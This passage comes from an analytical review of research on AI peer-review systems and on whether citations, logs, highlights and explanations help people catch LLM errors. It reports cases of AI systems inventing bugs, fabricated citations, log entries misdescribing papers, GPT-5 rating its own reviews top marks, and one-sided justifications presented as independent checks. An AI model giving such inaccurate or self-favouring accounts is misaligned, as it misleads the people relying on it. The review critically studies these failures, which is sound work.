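The labels may be another reason for the low scores. For one set, two models read the authors' *rebuttal*, their written reply to the reviewers, and marked a claim "Supported" if the authors agreed with it. A person settled disagreements. Authors know their paper well, so their agreement is informative. But they also want the paper accepted, so they may concede a doubtful point out of politeness or dispute a sound one. They may also agree with an opinion that no passage could support. These labels therefore measure whether the authors accepted a criticism, which is different from whether the paper supports it.

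The benchmark's own figures show how different the two are. For a second set of labels, the same two models read the paper and not the rebuttal, and again a person settled disagreements. The two sets agree on 175 of the 800 claims, or 21.9%. Multiplying the number of times each label appears in one set by the number of times it appears in the other gives the agreement to expect by chance:

(217 × 207 + 310 × 93 + 189 × 141 + 84 × 359) ÷ 800² = 20.4%

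The two sets agree barely more often than they would if one were shuffled. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues treat the 175 matches as a more reliable subset because they take agreement between different kinds of evidence as a sign that a claim is clear. With agreement so close to chance, many of the matches are probably coincidences.

This also affects the labels assigned by people, which matched the automated labels for 90.3% of the 300 claims. They cannot have matched both automated sets this well, because the two sets would then agree on at least 80% of the 300 claims, or about 242, and they agree on only 175 of all 800. One table in the paper names the set based on the manuscripts, but only 13% of the automated labels in that table are "Not Determined", which is close to the share in the rebuttal set (10.5%) and far from the share in the manuscript set (45%). The 300 claims also came from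 the rebuttal set. The high match therefore probably means that people and models interpreted the authors' replies in the same way. If so, the scores of 23% to 34% compare a model's reading of the paper with a label that describes the authors' reaction.

*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey of the field by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes two other systems that learn from rebuttals, RbtAct and GoodPoint. Both use author responses to train models to write more useful comments. Author responses suit that purpose better, because a comment that authors accept and act on has been useful to them.

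### A log behind each point

An AI reviewer can also record its evidence as it reads. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) designed *ProReviewer* to do this with a review log:

1. At each step, the agent reads a section of the paper or searches the paper for particular words.
2. It adds numbered entries to the log. An entry is a claim by the authors, a question or a note, and includes the section it came from.
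3. As it reads on, it updates the entries, for example by marking a claim as supported or weak, or a question as resolved.
4. It writes the strengths and weaknesses for the review. Each must cite at least one entry, and the software rejects any point that cites none or cites one that doesn't exist.

In one example, the paper under review describes Surf3R, a system that reconstructs 3D surfaces from photographs, and claims that it can complete a scene in under ten seconds. The agent logged this claim and noted that the number of photographs and the hardware were unclear. It then searched for "10 seconds", "GPU" and "inference time", and found the hardware used to train the system but not the hardware used to run it. The final review criticised the paper for leaving this out.

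A reader who doubts that criticism can see what the agent searched for and which sections it read. But ProReviewer cannot see figures, so it would miss a detail that appeared only in a chart. The log also marked the paper's speed claim "invalid", which is too strong because missing hardware details do not make the claim false. The review itself criticised only the missing details.

Two experts audited 120 points (strengths and weaknesses) from reviews of 30 papers. The cited log entries supported 118 of the points (98.3%), but only 150 of the 172 entries (87.2%) accurately described the paper under review. Of the 120 points, 101 (84.2%) passed both checks. Most failures therefore came from log entries that misdescribed the paper, which a reader who checked the review only against the log would miss.

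Some of these errors came from misread tables. In one case, the agent recorded 0.5251 for an experimental setting whose value was 0.5336, because it had read the row for a different setting. In other entries, the agent credited a paper with an explanation that the paper did not contain. For example, one paper reported that a method for shrinking models saved less computation than the reduction in size might suggest. The agent's log entry added that another part of the model accounted for most of the remaining computation, and this explanation was repeated in the review.

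The audit did not cover whether the reviewer had applied a fair standard or whether the criticism mattered. Half of the points were strengths, so the audit did not test criticism alone.

ProReviewer's log is more likely to be faithful than citations added to a finished text. At each step the agent has only the latest passage, the log, and the paper's title and table of contents, so any other information from earlier sections must come through the log. The agent could still cite one entry while relying on another, as with other citations.

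A prototype extends the log to judgements of novelty. When a paper claims to be the first to do something, a second agent searches for earlier papers and returns the three to five most closely related, with a line on how each overlaps with it. The main agent adds this to the log and can cite it in the review. A reader may still disagree about how much novelty is enough, but can check what was done in the earlier papers.

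### Pointing to a place in the paper

Many AI reviews look well grounded because they refer to many places in the paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) counted such references in reviews of 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026.

| Average per review | GPT-5 | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| References to figures | 29.8 | 0.5 |
| References to tables | 34.5 | 0.5 |
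| References to sections | 42.0 | 0.2 |
| Length in words | 3,447 | 454 |

Length explains only part of the difference. GPT-5 made about 31 of these references per 1,000 words, and human reviewers made fewer than three. GPT-5 had been prompted to cite evidence such as a section title or a figure number. The count also included only words like "Figure" or "Section" followed by a digit, so it would have missed a human reviewer's "Fig. 3" or line number.

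Fichtl and colleagues did not check whether the references were correct. There is some reason to doubt the references to figures, because the papers averaged 17 figures and the model received at most five from each. It could have read about the others in the text, but it could not have examined them.

GPT-5 also graded the reviews. It gave its own reviews 5 out of 5 for evidence on every paper and the human reviews an average of 2.5. The grading criteria included whether factual arguments were correct and grounded in the paper. But because GPT-5's reviews all received the same score, readers cannot use it to tell which of them have accurate references.

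A reference is useful if it lets the reader find the problem. *TADDLE* treats it as a defect when a reviewer cites a figure or formula without specific details. From "The results in Table 4 are unconvincing", the reader knows which table to open but not what to look for. If the critique is instead "Table 4 has no result for the older method", she can check it in seconds and may find that the critique is wrong.

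### Planted errors and invented ones

Researchers often test whether critics find real problems by planting errors in known locations. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to critique code, and tested it this way. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than paid contractors, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. Some contractors lacked the specialist knowledge the tasks required, so the comparison does not show how the best programmers would have done.

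CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead the person reading the critique. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. A programmer can often test a reported bug by running the code on an input that should trigger it, but most criticisms of a research paper or a policy memo cannot be tested so quickly.

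Teo and colleagues planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 AI papers. They first had a model map how each paper's claims and evidence depended on one another, so that they could separate errors in the main claims from errors in minor details. Their system, which used Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), wrote four reviews of each altered paper. When a contradiction affected a main claim, at least one of the four reviews identified it more than 70% of the time. The rate fell for contradictions further from the main claims.

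The same system did much worse on real errors in papers that their authors had withdrawn. It identified the stated reason for withdrawal in 16% of cases, or 26% counting similar concerns. Planted errors may be easier to notice because they interrupt the text. In an audit of 50 planted errors, human raters judged that 34% did not fit with the sentences around them. The withdrawn papers were also mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, whereas the system was designed for machine learning.

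The looser count needs care, as one paper shows. Its authors withdrew it because of a flaw in Lemma 9, a step in a mathematical proof. The AI review stated that the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 was "not convincingly established", particularly the algorithm in Lemma 9. This comment would have directed a reader to the flawed lemma, but it did not identify an error there, and a reviewer could make the same comment about a difficult but correct lemma.

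ProReviewer, which runs on a much smaller model, found 27% of the logical errors planted in three altered versions of each of 115 papers. The best of the other systems found 21%. These detection rates, like those of Teo and colleagues, do not count false alarms, so a system can raise many baseless criticisms without lowering its score. An editor who has to check each criticism would also want to know the false-alarm rate.

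Fang and colleagues also examined 150 of the errors that ProReviewer had missed. In about half of the cases where a result had been altered, the agent had not compared the number with the relevant table or figure. In 44% of the cases where a conclusion did not follow from the results, the log recorded the problem but the review left it out. If this sample is typical, the logs contained about 59% of the planted errors in conclusions, while the reviews reported 27%. A reader could find some of the missing errors in the log, but only by reading entries that the review does not cite, and the log for the Surf3R paper had 50 entries.

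## Why traces change trust, with or without checking

A log with 50 entries helps only if somebody reads it. Developers who add logs, citations and other traces to an LLM's output usually hope that users will trust the output when it deserves trust and doubt it when it doesn't. The argument for expecting this has five premises:

1. The trace is sound, meaning that it is faithful or that the cited source supports the claim.
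2. Users open the trace.
3. Opening it reveals the errors in the output.
4. Users who find an error act on it by correcting or rejecting the text.
5. Their trust therefore comes to match the output's reliability.

Many traces are unsound. Rao and colleagues estimate that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses cited by ten commercial systems had probably never existed. Longer lists of sources were no more reliable. GPT-5.1 cited about 46 addresses per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 11, but GPT-5.1's share of dead links was twice as high. A sound trace can also fail to reveal an error, as when a councillor opens Eastmere's evaluation and doesn't notice the sentence about the police. The other premises are about what people do and feel, which researchers can observe or ask about.

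### A sign of credibility and a means of checking

A reader can use a trace to check a claim, and then trust the claim more or less depending on whether it holds up. She can also skip the check and take the presence of a trace as a sign that the work behind the claim is solid, much as people trust a book with footnotes they never read. This raises her trust whether the claim is right or wrong.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose 100 people read statement (b) of the Tarnbrook memo, which overstates what Eastmere's evaluators found. Ten open the link, five of those notice the sentence about the police, and four of the five discard the claim. The link has protected this share of readers:

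10% × 50% × 80% = 4%

Suppose the link also raises trust by half a point on a ten-point scale among the 95 readers who notice nothing wrong, and lowers it by three points among the five who do. The average change is:

(95 × 0.5 − 5 × 3) ÷ 100 = +0.325

Average trust in an unsupported claim has gone up, even though half of the people who opened the link found the problem.

The two effects can also work against each other. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) builds on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means monitoring them less. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, doesn't watch the repair. By the same logic, a reader who is more trusting because of a citation is less likely to open that citation.

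### Relevant and random citations

Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people online in March 2024. Each typed ten questions of their own into a chatbot and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Each citation was a number, and its web address appeared when the user hovered over it.

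Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 got random ones, taken from other participants' questions. The other 110 got relevant ones, but the software found these by searching Google for the finished answer, so even they had no influence on the answer.

People who saw one or five citations gave higher trust ratings than people who saw none, and five citations did no better than one. The effect was small. The published test result, F(2, 3037) = 10.23, implies that the number of citations accounted for this share of the variation in ratings:

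(2 × 10.23) ÷ (2 × 10.23 + 3037) = 0.7%

The test also treated about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the test statistic would fall to 10.23 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 2.8, just below the usual significance threshold of about 3.0. The evidence that citations raised trust is therefore weaker than the reported significance level (p < 0.001) suggests.

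According to the paper's abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random. The main text supports this only indirectly. Answers with random citations were rated significantly lower than answers with relevant ones, but the text gives an average only for the randomly cited answers whose citations people had checked. Those averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not statistically significant. Random citations may have raised trust among people who didn't check them, but there is no sign that they raised it among people who did.

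It is also unclear why random citations got lower ratings, because they looked exactly like relevant ones until the user moved the mouse over them, which people did for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Even if each look at a random address had lowered trust by a full point, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.1 at that rate of checking. People who found one odd address may have distrusted later answers too, and 83 of the 197 people checked at least once. The two groups may also have differed from the start.

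People gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked than to those they didn't. Ding and colleagues take this as support for Baier's view, since people monitor what they doubt. But an irrelevant address could also have caused the doubt. The researchers recorded who checked and did not assign anyone to check, so they cannot separate these explanations.

### How often people open a trace

Hovering over a citation number is a weak form of checking, because the web address rarely shows whether the page supports the claim. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary web searches, using a month of browsing records from 900 US adults. About 18% of their Google searches in March 2025 produced an AI Overview, a generated summary with links to sources. Users opened a cited source in only about 1% of visits to result pages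 with an AI Overview.

That count covers only the first three cited links. The researchers also collected the summaries by rerunning the searches in April, so some users may have seen different links. Only a very large number of missed clicks would change the conclusion. People ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for query length and form, but the study was not an experiment, so it cannot show that the summaries made people stop.

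Most searches are probably not worth checking. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 students a reason to check by asking them to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, yet they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even for a chatbot whose references the researchers had rated as poor.

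People opened links much more often in an experiment at IBM. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, asked 148 employees to imagine being journalists whose reputations would suffer from mistakes. Each read four AI-written biographies of little-known people, each with a link to the person's Wikipedia page, and judged whether a statement about each person was correct. The five groups saw different versions of the biographies and opened the link at rates ranging from 37% to 60%.

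| Study | Task | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Everyday Google searches | Opening one of the first three cited links | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Rating trust in answers to one's own questions | Holding the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Judging the accuracy of answers | Clicking a reference | At most about 12% |
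| Do and Geyer | Judging a statement, with one link supplied | Clicking the link | 37% to 60% of tasks |

The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but the highest rates came from a task in which people had a specific statement to settle and a single trusted source to open. A councillor who has to vote on the night buses may be closer to that situation than to a casual search, though she has five statements to check and several documents to read.

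Low rates of checking matter less when many people can check. A published report has many readers, and it may be enough for one of them to check it and publish the results, as GPTZero did with KPMG's endnotes. In a private conversation with a chatbot, only the user can open the links.

Even researchers do not always check references. For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about AI tools and references and received 94 valid responses. Although 86.7% reported verifying references, 41.5% admitted copying a reference's details from the internet without checking them. Among those who used AI tools, 17.3% had cited an AI-suggested paper without reading the full text. Of the 30 who had recently reviewed papers for leading conferences, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly.

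Xu and colleagues plausibly suggest that people overstate their diligence, but the survey compares one self-report with another. Both answers can be true, because the question about copying asked whether people had *ever* done it. The researchers also excluded three people whose answers were the most clearly contradictory: they said they often copied references unchecked and also that they verified every detail.

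Their audit of published work comes closer to recording what researchers do. Among 56,381 papers on AI and computer security from 2020 to 2025, they found 604 with at least one reference that they could not trace to a real work. The share of such papers rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. A few of these works may exist but be poorly indexed. No author or reviewer caught the rest, although a search for the title would have raised doubts. The audit can't show how often authors checked the references that turned out to be real.

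### From doubt to action

A person can doubt an answer, check it and still use it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate scepticism, verification and reliance, three steps that studies often treat as one. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking.

One paper classified 18 studies of people using AI for a task. All 18 examined reliance, six examined verification and two examined scepticism, but none examined both verification and scepticism. If people in such a study accept fewer wrong answers after seeing citations, it is often unclear whether they checked the sources or became warier without checking.

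Encouraging people to be cautious about AI may not make them rely less on its specific claims. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues review, a measure focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. In another, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who saw no warning.

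An experiment at NASA found a similar gap between attitude and behaviour. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built a tool that compares a model's answers with research papers claim by claim:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a model splits the papers into claims, and software finds passages in the papers that may support each one.
2. When a user asks a question, one model writes an answer and another splits it into claims.
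3. A model selects the paper claims that are relevant to the question and pairs them with answer claims that mean the same thing.
4. The screen shows the paper claims that the answer included in teal and those it left out in red. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covered.

Twenty-six researchers and engineers each edited two drafts of about 300 words that an LLM had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other, which showed the matching passage from a paper when they clicked a highlighted sentence. The experiment therefore compared a detailed trace with a coarser one, and nobody worked without a trace.

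Average trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with the simpler interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a fall of 0.44 standard deviations. Editing hardly changed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (word changes ÷ words in the longer version)

An untouched draft scores 1. The averages were 0.73 with the simpler interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, and the difference was not statistically significant.

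This formula measures how much an editor changed, not whether the changes fixed anything. Suppose an editor changes "Night buses reduce drink-driving crashes" to "Night buses do not reduce drink-driving crashes". The software ignores common words such as "do" but keeps "not", so it counts one change in six words and gives a score of 0.83. The editor has reversed the claim, but a reader could infer from the score that she mostly accepted it. An editor who kept every error and added a paragraph of padding would get a lower score.

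Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer several explanations for why participants' editing did not change. They had asked people to aim for 20 minutes per task, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants rated PaperTrail as less usable, and learning a new tool may have taken attention away from the draft. The tool may also have raised some people's trust and lowered others', so that changes in their editing cancelled out. Finally, participants got no feedback on whether their edits had made the text more accurate, so they had little chance to learn when their doubts were justified.

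The sample was also small. Of the 38 people who finished the study, the researchers excluded 12, some because they rushed through without using the system and others because it was too slow for them to engage with it. Comparing the remaining 26 people with themselves will often miss an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation, so a modest change in editing is still possible.

PaperTrail may have lowered trust without users checking much. A short answer about four long papers has to leave out many relevant claims, and PaperTrail showed each omission in red. The colour alone could make a good answer look careless to someone who never read the claims. If so, users again treated the trace as a sign of the answer's quality, but in this case it reduced credibility.

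The researchers did not record who had found an error, so the lack of change in editing does not show that people ignore errors they know about. When Law and colleagues marked wrong figures in red, people rated the statements as inaccurate, but they had no decision to make based on those ratings.

Highlighting errors did not help people judge statements in Do and Geyer's experiment. One group saw the false parts of each biography highlighted in orange, based on labels from human fact-checkers. Anyone who followed the highlights should have judged nearly every statement correctly. This group was right 66% of the time, compared with 78% for people who saw plain text, but the difference was not statistically significant. The highlight group opened the Wikipedia link least often, in 37% of tasks. Some people may have treated the highlights as a substitute for checking without understanding what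 they meant, but the differences in link use could also be due to chance.

### Whether trust comes to match reliability

Trust and accuracy have no common unit, so a trust rating of 4 out of 7 is neither right nor wrong in itself. Researchers can test whether trust rises and falls with accuracy, but most of these experiments did not vary accuracy. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the same chatbot answered every group, so any trust that citations added came without a gain in accuracy. In the PaperTrail experiment, the same model answered in both conditions, and trust fell. Neither study measured the accuracy of the answers, so the results cannot show whether either change brought trust closer to the right level.

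Another IBM study, *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), showed 104 employees an answer about Beyoncé's films that was deliberately about half wrong, with a correct source beside it. After rating the plain answer, each person rated six versions that displayed *factuality scores*, which run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a word or phrase agrees with the source. Some versions coloured the text by its score, and others printed the number.

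Average trust rose from 2.63 out of 7 for the plain answer to between 3.21 and 3.62 for the versions with scores. In a second experiment with another 104 employees and questions about medicine and human resources, it rose from 2.75 to between 2.94 and 3.67. Five of those six increases were statistically significant. The versions with scores contained the same errors as the plain answers.

The extra trust may still have been reasonable, because the question was about trust in the AI system given how it presented the information, and a system that flags its own mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't. But the researchers set the scores by hand in the first experiment and calculated them from a known correct answer in the second. A real system would have no such answer, so it would sometimes mark true statements as doubtful and false ones as sound.

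Do and colleagues also divided people by whether they had first rated the plain answer as accurate. Those who had (17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second) lowered their trust after seeing the scores, while the rest raised theirs. The researchers suggest that scores might help to calibrate trust in both directions. However, a similar pattern could appear even if the scores had no effect, because people who give an unusually high or low rating once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time (regression to the mean). Everybody also saw the plain answer first. A group that rated the plain answer twice would have shown how much of the change was unrelated to the scores.

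Do and Geyer varied the accuracy of what people read. For two of their five groups, they removed the false parts of the biographies or made them vague, for example by changing "Paris in 1950" to "another country in the 1950s".

| What the group saw | Facts that were wrong | Rated correctness, 1 to 5 | Trust, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 43% | 3.15 | 3.22 |
| False parts highlighted | 43% | 2.78 | 3.23 |
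| True parts highlighted | 43% | 3.17 | 3.31 |
| False parts removed | None | 3.77 | 3.87 |
| False parts made vague | None | 3.78 | 3.87 |

Trust was higher in the groups that read accurate text, as the five-premise argument predicts. It rose because the researchers had hidden the errors, not because a trace had helped people find them. The model still got 43% of the facts wrong, and these two groups could not see which ones. Their higher trust was appropriate for the corrected text, but that text depended on human fact-checkers. If software filtered the text instead and missed some errors, those errors would remain in text that readers had more reason to trust.

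Trust was almost the same with the false parts highlighted (3.23) as with the original text (3.22). In the earlier IBM study, highlighting only the doubtful parts had raised trust. The results may differ because Do and colleagues' participants saw the plain answer and then the same answer with its errors marked, so the marks could look like an improvement. Do and Geyer's participants saw only one version, and a biography with many orange highlights may have looked unreliable. Chatbot users normally see one version of an answer, so comparing separate groups is closer to ordinary use.

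## Which traces help people catch errors

To test whether a trace helps people catch errors, researchers need answers they already know to be right or wrong. They show people these answers with different traces and record which answers people accept.

### Acceptance, sensitivity and bias

A trace is useful if it helps people accept more correct answers without accepting more wrong ones, or accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones. Many studies emphasise overall accuracy, the share of all judgements that were right, but this can stay almost the same while the rates at which people accept correct and wrong answers both change.

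Suppose a reader judges 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. With no trace, she accepts 69 of the correct answers and 31 of the wrong ones, so 69% of her judgements are right. With a fluent explanation below each answer, she accepts 84 of the correct answers and 50 of the wrong ones. Her accuracy is almost unchanged at 67%, but she accepts 19 more wrong answers.

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates *sensitivity* (d′), how well she tells correct answers from wrong ones, from *response bias* (c), her general tendency to accept or reject answers:

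d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of correct answers she accepts and F is the share of wrong answers she accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(31%) is about −0.5. A sensitivity of zero means she accepts wrong answers as readily as correct ones, and a negative bias means she leans towards accepting. In the example, the explanations leave her sensitivity at 1.0 but move her bias from 0 to −0.5, so she becomes more willing to accept answers without getting better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of accuracy and agreement miss this kind of shift.

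Being more willing to accept answers is not always harmful. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for someone who forms her own view first and then sees the AI's. If R is her accuracy alone and M is the AI's accuracy, the accuracy of her final answers is:

R × M + R × (1 − M) × (1 − F) + (1 − R) × M × H

Here H and F describe how often she switches to the AI's answer when the two disagree. Suppose she is right 60% of the time on her own. At the rates from the example, working with an AI that is right 80% of the time makes her right 78% of the time without explanations and 81% with them. If the AI is right only 40% of the time, she is right 60% of the time without explanations and 55% with them. Whether the same shift in bias helps or harms her depends on how often the AI is right.

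A third measure starts from the answers that people accept. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, define *false trust* as the share of these that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

For the reader in the example, false trust is 31 ÷ 100 = 31% without explanations and 50 ÷ 134 = 37% with them. False trust depends heavily on the share of answers that are wrong. If 90% of the answers had been correct, the same reader's false trust with explanations would have been 6%. Comparing false trust between studies is therefore misleading unless they used a similar mix of correct and wrong answers.

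### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately. They asked 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. The answer was accompanied by a paragraph of supporting details (the explanation), three links to web pages (the sources), both, or neither. Everyone saw each of these four combinations once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one.

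The bottom three rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |

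With neither, people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. The wrong answer often sounded more plausible because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer.

Explanations mostly made people more willing to accept answers. They multiplied the odds of accepting a correct answer by about 1.8, but people also accepted more wrong answers, catching only 17.2% of the errors with an explanation compared with 21.8% without one. Measuring only overall accuracy would have missed this decline, because accuracy rose by about three points.

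By contrast, when people saw links to sources but no explanation, they accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, and their bias toward accepting answers hardly changed. The increase for correct answers was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the effects on correct and wrong answers was. People still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

One reason is that most people did not open the links. They clicked a source in about 26% of the cases where they had any, and 189 of the 308 never clicked one. When the model's answer was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the gap may overstate how much clicking helped. Those who opened a source still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the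 pages were genuine and generally accurate.

People may check more when they are being watched. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud on a video call while using ChatGPT. When sources were available, they opened them about 64% of the time. They also learned less from explanations than they thought. Many took ChatGPT's supporting details as a description of how it had reached its answer, but such text often doesn't describe that process.

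Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained evidence against the answer. Theta's explanation about Brazil, for example, put the country's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave the figures as about 213 million out of 430 million, or roughly half. People still accepted most of the answers with contradictory explanations (69.7%), compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions were already in the generated text, not randomly assigned, so the three questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

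People check evidence much more often when the task is built around it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people could open two passages of evidence for each claim. According to the summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. Explanations did not increase overreliance, and people often used the passages to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Explanations may therefore do less harm when people are asked to compare them with the evidence and can do so easily.

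### A document, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made people consult the evidence and varied its form. They asked 162 people to check AI-generated answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered points such as where the study took place, what threatened the animal and what the researchers recommended. About 30% of the answers were wrong.

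One group got the full article, another got the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the last got an explanation written by an LLM. The researchers excluded articles for which people had hardly opened this material, so the results concern people who at least looked at it.

| | Full article | Three passages | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
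| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (derived) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers accepted (derived) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The differences in accuracy were small and not statistically significant, but the groups made different kinds of mistakes. The last two rows come from combining accuracy with acceptance. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, then:

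accuracy = 0.7 × H + 0.3 × (1 − F)
acceptance = 0.7 × H + 0.3 × F

Subtracting the first line from the second removes H and gives F = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6. For the LLM explanations, F is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 60%, so people caught about 40% of the errors.

These derived figures are approximate, because 30% was an average and the exclusions may have changed the mix a little. They agree with Irons and colleagues' own comparison for wrong answers alone, in which the group with LLM explanations caught significantly fewer errors than the others. That group was 1.18 standard deviations below the group with the full article and 1.78 below the group with passages, so the groups rank in the same order as in the derived figures.

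In a set of 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, readers with LLM explanations would miss about 18 errors and reject one correct answer. Readers with passages would miss about six errors and reject 11 correct answers. Whether the extra rejections are worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A wrong figure in a medical database could do lasting harm, whereas rejecting a correct one may only mean somebody has to look it up again.

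Sensitivity, calculated from the derived rates, was about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the explanations. Bias was about −0.3, −0.1 and −1.2, respectively. The explanations therefore mainly made people much readier to accept answers, and only slightly reduced their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

People may have had good reason to be readier to accept the answers, because they were told that a different AI would check each one and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. But the prompt told the model to justify the answer, so people often read a one-sided defence that they thought was an independent check. Sometimes the model explained why a wrong answer was wrong anyway, and the researchers left those explanations in. The result gives strong reason to worry about explanations that users mistake for checks, but it is weaker evidence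 about explanations that are honestly labelled or that come from a model told to look for errors.

The explanations also increased trust in the system that wrote the answers. People who saw them rated their trust in it at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people who saw the full article and 4.3 among those who saw the passages. All three groups trusted the supporting material itself about equally.

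People with short traces were less accurate than people with the full article when judging answers that combined information from several parts of the article. Irons and colleagues call these *synthesized* answers, such as lists of threats and summaries of findings. On simple answers, such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate. On synthesized answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with LLM explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary depends on, and readers who can't find support for a correct summary may reject it. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but most statements in a policy memo or a literature review are closer to a synthesized answer than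 to a location.

### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues tested reasoning traces on people who could follow an argument but mostly could not solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and showed each one eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each of the five conditions had 25 people, and everyone earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

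Sensitivity in the table is calculated from the published rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
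| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

In the table, people who saw the full reasoning trace accepted many more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. People who saw the summary accepted slightly fewer wrong answers. Only the arguments for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. The abstract says that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but these results do not support that claim for reasoning traces.

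False trust was highest when people saw no explanation, although the paper's introduction reports that traces and post-hoc explanations increased it. Palod and colleagues suggest in a footnote that people with limited knowledge of the subject could not tell correct from wrong answers when they saw only the answer. This is plausible, because half of the answers were wrong, so people who accepted answers at random would have had a false trust of about 50%, close to the 47.3% in this condition. But it would also mean that the traces gave people some useful information.

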